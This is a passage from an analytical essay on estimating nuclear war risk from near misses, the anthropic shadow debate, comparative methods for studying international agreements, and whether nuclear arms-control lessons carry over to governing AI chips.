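| 3.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 5% | 2% | 40% |

The clean record is evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Such a record is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, although a 1% risk implies roughly ten times as much danger.

Neither assumption is realistic. The risk was higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year, and a crisis in one year can make the next more or less dangerous. If the risk varies, the calculation still puts an upper limit on the total risk, but it doesn't rule out a few very dangerous years. According to the engineer Martin Hellman, Kennedy later put the odds of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk in 1962 was 50%, a constant risk of up to 2.8% in each of the other 80 years would still pass the same test.

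Counting from after August 1945 also leaves out the one nuclear war that has happened. Baum and colleagues include it, which gives one war in the 72 years up to when they wrote, but they consider this a bad estimate of the present risk too. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, and nobody could retaliate. The risk also changes with world politics, and several incidents since then might have ended in nuclear war.

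### What near misses add

Hellman compares the years since 1945 to tosses of a coin that has always landed on tails. Someone who records only the results learns little about how the coin is weighted. They would learn more by also noting that the coin fell flat at once on most tosses but once teetered on its edge, as Hellman thinks it did in 1962.

In 2008 he turned this into a calculation, which Baum and colleagues explain. He divided the path to a full-scale war into steps and multiplied them:

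yearly rate of war = rate of initiating events × chance that one becomes a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon × chance that this escalates to full-scale war

Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He estimated 0.06 initiating events a year, with a one in three chance that each becomes a crisis like the one over Cuba. He had no historical record for the last two numbers, so he tried values between 0.1 and 0.5 for each. Those two guesses account for the whole 25-fold range in his result, which runs from about 0.0002 to 0.005 wars a year, or from one war in 5,000 years to one in 200.

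The historical figures also contain less information than they seem to. They come from three initiating events in about fifty years, one of which became a crisis. Multiplying the yearly rate of initiating events (3/50) by the share that became crises (1/3) gives 1/50, which is just the rate of one crisis in fifty years. If historians found three more confrontations that ended without becoming crises, the rate of initiating events would double, the share that became crises would halve, and the estimated risk of war would stay the same. Such discoveries could still teach diplomats how to defuse a confrontation early, but only new evidence about crises themselves and how far they went, such as what happened on B-59, can change the estimate.

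Baum and colleagues extend the method to 14 scenarios, which fall into two groups. In one, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and strikes first anyway. In the other, it wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack and thinks it is retaliating. The total rate is the sum of the two:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of serious threats × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs in an attack × chance that one leads to a strike)

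The missile crisis belongs in both groups, because an American invasion could have provoked a deliberate strike and false alarms could have provoked a mistaken one. The researchers also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to estimate probabilities. That would have required judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree sharply about this. A 2014 report for the British institute Chatham House found that many incidents came quite close. In 2017 the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued that none since 1945 had come close.

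Suppose, as an invented example, that there have been ten serious incidents in 81 years. If each had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the average risk from such incidents was about 0.12% a year. If each had a 5% chance, it was about 0.6%, and if each had a 20% chance, about 2.5%. The chance of getting through all ten without a war would be 90%, 60% and 11% respectively, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't rule out any of these estimates. Studying near misses makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the estimate still varies twentyfold depending on how close the historian thinks they came to war.

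Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a broader disagreement among scholars about whether the threat of nuclear use in crises is usually remote. The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests comparing cases in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with cases in which they could have considered it but never seriously did. This would be more informative than a longer list of close calls, because it could show what the close calls have in common.

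Bennett also points out that secrecy keeps any public list of close calls incomplete, so he thinks such a list can help set a lower bound on the risk. That is right if the listed incidents were truly close. But people may have exaggerated some of them in retelling, as they apparently did with B-59's vote. The list would then include incidents that were less close than reported, while still omitting secret ones.

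### Safety or luck

The same incident can look like proof that safeguards work or proof that they nearly failed. *A Limit to Safety*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the two schools of thought behind these readings. High reliability theorists think that well-designed organisations can run very hazardous technologies extremely safely. Normal accident theorists think that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. A long run without accidents cannot settle the matter, because a serious accident could still follow.

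Scott Sagan's *The limits of safety* tested the two theories on American nuclear forces and found many unreported near-accidents, including false warnings during the missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a training tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Nobody retaliated, but the training meant to prepare the operators helped cause the false alarm, which is the kind of interaction that normal accident theorists expect. Sagan also argues that adding backup devices often creates hidden ways for several to fail at once, and that organisations' own interests limit what they learn from near-accidents.

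Another of his cases is harder to count as a success. When the crisis began, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a routine test. The base armed other missiles with nuclear warheads, and on 26 October it launched the test missile anyway. No safeguard prevented the launch from looking like an attack. It did no harm because the Soviet Union either did not notice it or did not mistake it for one.

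A reasonable way to separate safety from luck is to ask what stopped an incident and whether it would work again. Ten false alarms stopped by the same rule, such as a requirement that two independent sensors agree, would be good evidence for the rule, while ten stopped by different accidents of timing and personality would be evidence of danger. For B-59, the answer depends on which source one believes. If regulations required three officers to agree and one refused, a safeguard worked as intended. But it was mostly luck if the outcome depended on a man with a signal lamp happening to stand on the stairs and on the brigade's chief of staff being on that submarine rather than one of the other three.

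People who lived through the crisis aren't neutral judges of it. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, put the peaceful outcome down to "plain dumb luck". If skill had ended the crisis, his advice would have been wrong. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war was also a personal impression, and high odds made his achievement look greater.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Benoît Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence is dangerous in itself, because leaders who think they can control a nuclear crisis may be more willing to enter one. He reviews research on how far anyone can predict or control such crises, and examines why people have failed to learn from them, especially in France. His concern is a good reason to plan as if luck played a large part in 1962, but it doesn't show how large that part was. If a historian attributes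 every peaceful ending to luck, the claim becomes hard to test.

### Whether survivors underestimate the risk

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people will systematically underestimate any danger that could have wiped them out, because they can only look back on a history in which they survived. They mostly have natural dangers in mind, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Baum and colleagues cite their argument as a reason to think the risk of nuclear war is higher than its historical frequency suggests.

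Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period, which humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives in only 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 worlds with survivors, 50 have had an eruption, which is 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving the event approaches zero, and they conclude that history can give no confidence at all about events that nobody would survive.

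In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies that the anthropic shadow argument leaves out half of the evidence. Among worlds that survive, a given number of past eruptions points to a higher true rate. But surviving so long points to a lower one, because most worlds with frequent eruptions perish. In his analysis the two effects cancel, so survivors can, as usual, estimate the true rate from the frequency they observe.

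To check these effects with numbers, suppose a world has survived 11 periods and had one eruption. Its inhabitants know they have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and they want to compare eruption rates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

| | Rate of 1 in 2 | Rate of 1 in 11 | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 281 to 1 |
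| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right about the second row, but the first row outweighs it. The survivors should strongly prefer the rate of 1 in 11, the same rate they would get by simply counting eruptions. The factor of 5.5 instead concerns how many past eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that the true rate is 1 in 2.

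Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can estimate the rate of eruptions by counting them, without survivorship bias. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same facts about the Earth as Jill, so if she should conclude that eruptions are rare, he should too. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar point with a planet whose sky stays blue only if there has been no catastrophe. Once its inhabitants know their history, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

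This reply also qualifies the earlier example of 2,000 worlds in a crisis, half facing a 10% chance of destruction and half a 50% chance. Historians in every surviving world find the same record, but 64% of those worlds are in the safer group, compared with half at the start. A historian who knows only that her world survived should therefore lean towards thinking that the crisis was less dangerous, but only slightly, because surviving one crisis is weak evidence.

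Philosophers have not settled the underlying question. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on a contested choice about how people should treat known chances when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), a recent paper on life in the universe, still treats the choice of which population of observers someone should consider herself typical of as a problem. But Thomas's answer seems better here, because the alternative requires Jack and Jill to disagree about volcanoes even though they share all the evidence about them.

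For nuclear war, this disagreement makes little difference to the risk estimate, because most nuclear wars would probably leave some historians alive. If historians survived nine in ten such wars and the yearly risk were 1%, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would raise the estimate by only about 11%. Secrecy is a much bigger problem. The public first heard about the torpedo on B-59 after 33 years, and only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and a radio officer was willing to talk to a journalist. Researchers know far less about what has happened on Chinese, Pakistani or North Korean bases.

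## Comparing several episodes at once

The ozone hole and the missile crisis both alarmed governments, and international agreements followed both. But two episodes can't show how often an alarm ends in an agreement, or what is missing when it doesn't, so some researchers have compared larger groups of episodes. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they scored each case and on whether they chose their explanation before or after looking at the cases.

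### The same questions for every case

Alexander George and Andrew Bennett describe a method called structured, focused comparison in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005). A comparison is structured if the researcher asks the same questions about every case, and focused if the questions cover only what bears on her research problem. She should write the questions before she knows the answers. Otherwise she will tend to ask about whatever makes each case interesting. She might ask about expert networks in the ozone case and the veto in the 1946 atomic talks, and learn nothing about vetoes in the first case or experts in the second.

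*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements by their purpose, their powers, how members make decisions, and a case in which a state broke the rules or was suspected of it. These are the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls. The paper's first lesson is that verification is essential, because the Biological Weapons Convention had none and the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff.

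Their own case studies cast some doubt on this lesson. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002. In Iran, unlike in the Soviet case, inspectors could then visit and establish that the country had broken its obligations. Inspection may therefore be better at confirming violations than at discovering them. A fifth question, about who discovered each violation and how long it took, would have tested this across all five agreements.

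Wasil and colleagues also give two reasons why the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001. They write in the case study that it thought the protocol would not detect cheating, and in the lessons that it wanted to protect proprietary information. The United States may well have had both reasons, but only the second supports the paper's lesson that agreements must balance transparency against privacy. All five cases are agreements that were reached, so the comparison can't show why other negotiations failed.

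### Looking for combinations

Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in *The Comparative Method* (1987), is a more formal way to compare cases. In its simplest version, the researcher codes each condition and the outcome as present or absent in each case, then lists which combinations of conditions went with the outcome. She then removes conditions that made no difference. For example, if treaties followed whenever there was a suitable institution and a clear culprit, with or without a ready solution, she can drop the solution from that combination.

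The method is useful when causes work only in combination. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), American officials had fully drafted an amendment to phase down HFCs years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. The draft sped up agreement once the politics changed but achieved little until then. A researcher who studied ready solutions and politics separately could easily miss this.

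The drawback is that every extra condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Five conditions allow 32 combinations, and a researcher with few cases will have no evidence about most of them.

### When warnings led to agreements

The Option Space's essay on warnings is an informal comparison of this kind. It defines a warning broadly, as any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to policymakers and the public, and examines when such events lead to international agreements. It selects cases that are well documented, distinct from one another and fairly often mentioned in discussions of AI governance, and that vary in how much cooperation followed.

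The four main cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in 1979 led to American reforms and voluntary international safety reviews, but no treaty. After Chernobyl in 1986, states agreed on two conventions within five months. After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO), without the United States, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 that has no direct powers of enforcement.

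From these cases, the essay derives five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing institution that can convene states and draft a treaty, clear evidence of what caused the harm, harm that crosses borders, political incentives to cooperate, and a ready solution. The table reduces the essay's account of each case to yes-or-no entries.

| | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution | Agreement |
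|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Several of these codes are disputable. When states signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet shown what caused the ozone hole, and DuPont had patents on substitutes but no finished product. A stricter coder would put "no" in both columns. Political alignment is the hardest condition to code fairly, because the best evidence that governments were willing to agree is usually that they agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1986, as the United States and China were in 2020, yet the essay treats politics as favourable in the first case and as an obstacle in the second. That may be right, but a coder needs evidence of alignment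 that was observable before the outcome.

Even if every code is correct, the four cases cover only three of the 32 possible combinations of conditions, because Chernobyl and the ozone hole share one. Many different rules therefore fit the evidence. There are 31 rules of the form "an agreement follows if and only if these conditions are all present", one for each way to choose one or more of the five conditions. If COVID-19 counts as a failure, 22 of these rules fit all four cases. One requires political alignment alone, another requires only a clear cause and cross-border harm, and a third requires all five conditions.

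COVID-19 could count as a success, because states did adopt an agreement. Changing that one entry in the last column would leave only six rules that fit. None of them includes a clear cause or political alignment, the two of the five conditions that COVID-19 was supposed to illustrate.

Statisticians call this problem overfitting. An explanation that captures the accidents of the cases used to build it predicts new ones badly. Anyone who reads about Chernobyl and Three Mile Island can easily think of 30 differences between them. Suppose a researcher considers 30 conditions that have nothing to do with treaties, each present in half of all episodes by chance. With two successes and two failures, any one condition has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in both successes and absent from both failures. The chance that at least one of the 30 fits perfectly is 1 − (15/16)^30, or about 86%. With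 ten successes and ten failures, it would be about 0.003%.

The essay acknowledges some of this, describing its conditions as a rough map and warning against using them as a predictive model. Each condition is also plausible for reasons other than the comparison. For instance, the record of who drafted the conventions after Chernobyl shows the IAEA's role. This is evidence about a mechanism and doesn't depend on comparing episodes.

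### A second comparison of crises

Chatham House similarly compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It chose them because they differed in global impact, in how much countries' outcomes depended on each other, and in how people responded. It concluded that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because the harm was similar for all major economies, institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and a few bodies had the authority to act quickly.

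Two of these, institutions and a clear cause, also appear in The Option Space's list. This gives both some support, but less than it seems, because the two studies score COVID-19, the one main case they share, differently. The Option Space says WHO existed but was not enough, which makes the case evidence that institutions are insufficient. Chatham House treats the same case as evidence that institutions are necessary, because it says WHO was already weak and could not enforce anything, leaving no institutional foundations to build on. The IAEA could not enforce anything by itself in 1986 either, so a coder who marks COVID-19 down for WHO's weakness should apply the same standard to the IAEA and Chernobyl.

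They also disagree about the outcome. The Option Space counts the Pandemic Agreement as a binding treaty with serious limitations, while Chatham House thinks the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture.

### Testing the conditions on unused cases

A proper test would use episodes that played no part in choosing the conditions. The researcher would first define "institution", "cross-border harm" and "agreement", and set a time limit, such as five years after the event. She would then include every event that meets a stated rule, so that she couldn't leave out awkward ones. Ideally, people who did not know the outcome would code the conditions from documents written before it, which is feasible for obscure events but hard for famous ones.

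The Option Space suggests some candidates for future work, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. It also mentions a few episodes in passing that would make awkward tests:

- The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was available, but states adopted only a non-binding plan. Whether this fits the five conditions depends on how much harm outside Japan counts as cross-border harm. The conventions of 1986 also already existed, so there was less left to agree.
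- After the SARS outbreak of 2003, states revised the International Health Regulations, which are binding. The essay doesn't count this as a new treaty because it happened within an existing framework, but so did the Montreal Protocol.
- The missile crisis did almost no physical harm across borders, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months.

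The conditions would also have to predict outcomes better than a simple guess. If only one warning in five leads to an agreement, someone who always predicts "no agreement" will be right 80% of the time. A rule that gets 15 of 20 new cases right (75%) would be less accurate than that, although it could still be useful if it identified most of the agreements.

### Surveying past attempts at arms control

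Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, avoid one weakness of the five-agreement comparison by including failures. Their survey runs from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained states' behavior, even without a treaty, and as a failure if states signed a treaty and then ignored it.

They explain the results by desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes and its threat to stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many states need to take part. Military value matters most. For example, states have mostly kept to the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, partly because they can still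 use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

Scharre and Lamberth's most useful finding is that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombers allowed attacks on some targets but not others, and in wartime states came to attack the forbidden targets too. Treaties on landmines and cluster munitions appear to be exceptions, because their definitions contain complicated exemptions. The American-Soviet missile treaties also appear to be exceptions, which Scharre and Lamberth explain by noting that only two states had to agree and that the rules applied in peacetime.

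These explanations are sensible, but each exception adds another factor, taken from the same history it is used to explain. Perceived horribleness is particularly flexible. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. If the main sign that people found a weapon horrible is that they banned it, the concept can't explain the ban. A researcher could measure perceived horribleness independently of the ban, for instance from newspapers and soldiers' letters written before anyone proposed one.

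### A theory tested across technologies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), instead start with a theory about technologies that have both civilian and military uses, then check it against every kind of weapon or weapon platform that meets their definition. They find 24 such technologies since early modern times and count 29 cases, because some of the technologies changed character over time.

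States need to know enough about each other to detect cheating, but an inspector who sees enough to do that may also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how serious these problems are.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judge this by the technology's physical properties, how states develop it, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly states could convert it to military use. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, judged by its range of uses and its cost. When integration is high, each inspection risks revealing more information.

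| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Inspection is risky, but states need less of it: warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection but can tolerate it: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | States need close inspection and can't tolerate it: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 (5 cases) |

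Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and their main finding is that arms control has almost always failed there. Only one of its five cases produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. In the other three groups, states often reached agreements, usually in the form expected from the theory. They accepted IAEA inspections of nuclear plants, which reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because battleships are easy to tell apart from merchant ships.

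The most convincing evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand, and the two sides agreed on limits.

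Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to identify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no provisions for verifying its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because American officials thought they could recognise such weapons themselves. Then spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Hostility between the superpowers can't fully explain these failures, since the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 and another on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

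Vaynman and Volpe have 29 cases for four combinations, or about seven cases per combination, whereas The Option Space has one case for every eight combinations. Their higher ratio makes overfitting much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they coded the cases themselves, knowing the history, and chose the dates at which a technology changed groups. For example, they set the boundary for both missiles and satellites at 1970, which puts the Outer Space Treaty just before the change and the first missile limits just after it. They support these codes with intelligence reports from the time, but independent coders would help more.

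It is also unclear what result in the dead zone would count against the theory. Vaynman and Volpe say that even the Biological Weapons Convention supports it, because the convention had serious verification problems. If failed negotiations and weak agreements both support the theory, only a well-verified agreement could refute it.

Their results also depend on counting formal agreements. Scharre and Lamberth list anti-satellite weapons as an example of successful restraint, because the superpowers refrained from pursuing them even though there was no treaty. Vaynman and Volpe use the same weapons as their leading example of failure. Both can be right, since states may have other reasons to hold back from a technology even when a treaty on it would be impossible to verify.

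Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. However, they did not test their theory on technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this sort. Their prediction may be correct, but their test does not directly support it.

### Weapons without a substitute

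Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that there is no clear historical case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it, a claim that a single counterexample could refute.

They set aside three apparent counterexamples. They exclude the Biological Weapons Convention because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better, as British analysts said at the time. They exclude the Outer Space Treaty because it limited deployment, not development, and few people thought the banned weapons would be effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that they think would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked promising.

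Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they show how the claim could become impossible to refute. Someone can always say that a weapon that states gave up can't have been very important to them. To prevent this, researchers should judge importance from evidence that predates the agreement, such as budgets and war plans. The British assessment of biological weapons is good evidence of this kind. For missile defence, researchers should consider what American and Soviet planners believed about the systems in 1972, not how well the systems would have worked.

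A clear counterexample would be an agreement that stopped major powers from developing a weapon that their planners considered vital and that had no substitute, and that those powers obeyed for a decade or more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 probably comes closest. The leading naval powers limited their battleships when many admirals still thought battleships decisive. But they kept large battleship fleets and competed in cruisers instead, and Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s.

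Emery-Xu and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that no precedent exists for verified limits on development that bind the major powers. This claim is harder to defend, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing chemical weapons, applies to the United States, Russia and China, and allows short-notice inspections that members can't refuse. Their table of governance options even lists the convention as a precedent for international verification. The convention doesn't refute the narrower claim, because armies have other ways to kill soldiers, but it shows that major powers have accepted intrusive inspection in principle.

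The lack of a precedent is stronger evidence the more often major powers have seriously tried. The atomic negotiations of 1946 were one attempt, and the Reykjavik summit of 1986, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed deep nuclear cuts, was arguably another. If there have been three independent attempts and all failed, the calculation used for the years without nuclear war gives an upper limit of 63% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. With ten failures, the limit would fall to 26%. A list of treaties can't show how many attempts there were, because it leaves out the proposals that never became treaties.

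## Judging whether a lesson carries over to AI

Even if historians agreed on how inspections had kept governments from building nuclear weapons, someone would still have to decide whether inspections would work for AI. People often approach this by listing the similarities and differences between nuclear weapons and AI.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities between the two technologies, for instance that both pose catastrophic risks, and ten differences, for instance that only AI is led by the private sector. They conclude that the differences matter more.

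### Why counting similarities is the wrong test

Klyman and Piliero are right not to rely on the count of similarities and differences, because it depends on how finely someone divides the features. They list "dual use" and "military applications" as two similarities, though the first already includes the second. Someone who merged them would get nine similarities and ten differences without having learned anything new about AI.

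Each entry is relevant to some lessons and not others. The risk of miscalculation matters a great deal to whether the United States and China need a hotline, but it hardly affects whether inspectors could keep track of chips. AI's resemblance to human intelligence doesn't affect chip tracking either.

John Stuart Mill made a similar point about the moon in *A System of Logic* (1843). Life on earth depends on air and water, and the moon seems to have neither, so its resemblances to the earth, such as being solid, roughly spherical and lit by the sun, are no reason to expect inhabitants there.

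The philosopher Mary Hesse developed this idea in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal links among the features of each. On her account, an analogy supports a prediction only if, in the familiar case, the shared features are causally linked to the predicted feature, and the new case is not known to lack anything essential to that link.

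The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people interpret analogies by carrying over connected relations and ignoring isolated features. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system ignores the sun's heat and colour, and infers that the atom's heavy centre attracts lighter bodies, which therefore circle it. This explains why some analogies are persuasive, but does not show whether they are true. A neat causal account of the atomic bomb's history is easy to apply to AI even if the account is inaccurate.

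### A procedure for checking a transfer

A researcher can apply Hesse's test to a precedent in four steps:

1. State the mechanism, from the cause to the outcome, one step at a time.
2. List the conditions that each step needed. These are the lesson's scope conditions, meaning the circumstances that must hold for it to apply.
3. Check each condition against AI, using evidence with a date.
4. Where a condition is missing, say what happens to the lesson.

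A lesson may still carry over to AI when one of its conditions is missing, either because something else serves the same purpose or because the lesson holds for fewer actors or for a shorter time. But if the missing condition is necessary and nothing can replace it, the lesson fails, no matter how many of the other conditions hold.

The second step is often the hardest, because people disagree about what a mechanism needed in order to work. Klyman and Piliero argue that a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear programmes made it much easier to stop the bomb from spreading. Power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, but an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

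The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects this kind of argument. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. If she is right, the condition is a line that governments can agree on and inspectors can check, not a natural one. AI could in principle meet this condition, for instance with a limit on the computing power used to train a model. But nuclear negotiators could measure how enriched uranium was and knew what that meant for a bomb, while computing power is a much rougher guide to what a model can do.

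### Four technologies and four characteristics

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics. His comparison is better than a tally because he says which features of AI would make each precedent useful.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
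| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He then considers three scenarios. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, a body like the IAEA might help, provided governments agree on the risks. If the risks are minimal, governments could fund research and leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If the risks are substantial but the barriers are low, he warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption and prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules.

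These conditional conclusions are useful when nobody knows how AI will develop, but AI can fit more than one scenario at once. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, as in the first scenario, while running a model someone else has released takes far less, as in the third.

Vermeer doesn't show that his characteristics caused the outcomes. He says he chose a subset of characteristics that one or more of the four technologies share. One of these, having controllable physical assets, does seem to separate success from failure, because encryption is the only technology without such assets and he presents its governance as a cautionary tale.

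His own histories suggest that this pattern is misleading, since two of the technologies had both a success and a failure. American officials gained cryptography researchers' cooperation and later lost it, though algorithms were no more tangible at the start than at the end. Biologists kept to a voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Both kinds of work relied on physical materials. If the physical assets stayed much the same, they can't explain why the outcome changed.

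According to Vermeer, the level of agreement on the rules among the people involved did change. He makes consensus one of his main themes but leaves it out of the table. Commercial interests also grew in both cases, and they could have weakened the consensus or caused the failures more directly. The internet doesn't help settle this, because its "success" was rapid growth under rules that its developers wanted anyway. If consensus mattered most, finding out whether AI developers agree about the dangers is more important than finding out whether anyone can count their chips.

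### From fissile material to AI chips

Controls on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, are a popular model for controls on AI chips. These controls may have restrained some governments that expected to be caught and punished if they diverted declared material or built a secret plant.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. The table uses many of the paper's points, including its caveats, to check whether the conditions that the nuclear mechanism needed also hold for AI.

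| Condition in the nuclear case | AI chips | What happens to the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build the weapon without the material | The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, but some dangerous narrow models may need few | It covers only large projects |
| Production is difficult and concentrated | A single company controls some steps in making advanced chips | It is stronger than in the nuclear case |
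| Inspectors can measure what matters | They can count chips, but a count doesn't show what the chips are computing | It depends on new technology |
| Secret activity leaves traces | Chips aren't radioactive, but large data centres use a lot of power | It is weaker, especially for small sites |
| Nobody can copy the product | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them | It fails for models that have been released or stolen |
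| The amount needed stays roughly the same | Better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given capability | It holds for a limited time |
| Major powers want the controls to work | This is doubtful in late 2026 | Without their support, inspectors can achieve little |

Supply is the strongest part of the analogy. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the main nuclear export-control list, so chips may be easier to control than those goods in this respect.

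The comparison between nuclear material and AI chips is weakest on copying. Knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. A trained model, by contrast, already contains the result of the computing used to train it, and running it takes much less hardware than training it did. Even if inspectors had tracked every chip perfectly, they would have no further control over a model once its weights were public.

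In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues for "qualified optimism". He proposes building verification into the chips used for very large training runs, for example with a log of their activity that would reveal any tampering. Inspectors would check that these mechanisms were present and intact.

Baker thinks the main obstacles would be secrecy, cost, and a lack of precedents and legal powers. He argues that, with enough preparation, none would be worse than obstacles that nuclear agreements have overcome. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so governments might agree to disclose the locations of data centres. Inspectors under the New START treaty counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the warheads' design.

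This shows that the obstacles are not obviously fatal, but it doesn't show that an AI agreement could overcome them all together. Different nuclear agreements dealt with different problems, and an AI agreement might face all of them at once. The preparations Baker describes also include the hardest task, which is to invent a way of checking what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control for AI to fail because of that same problem.

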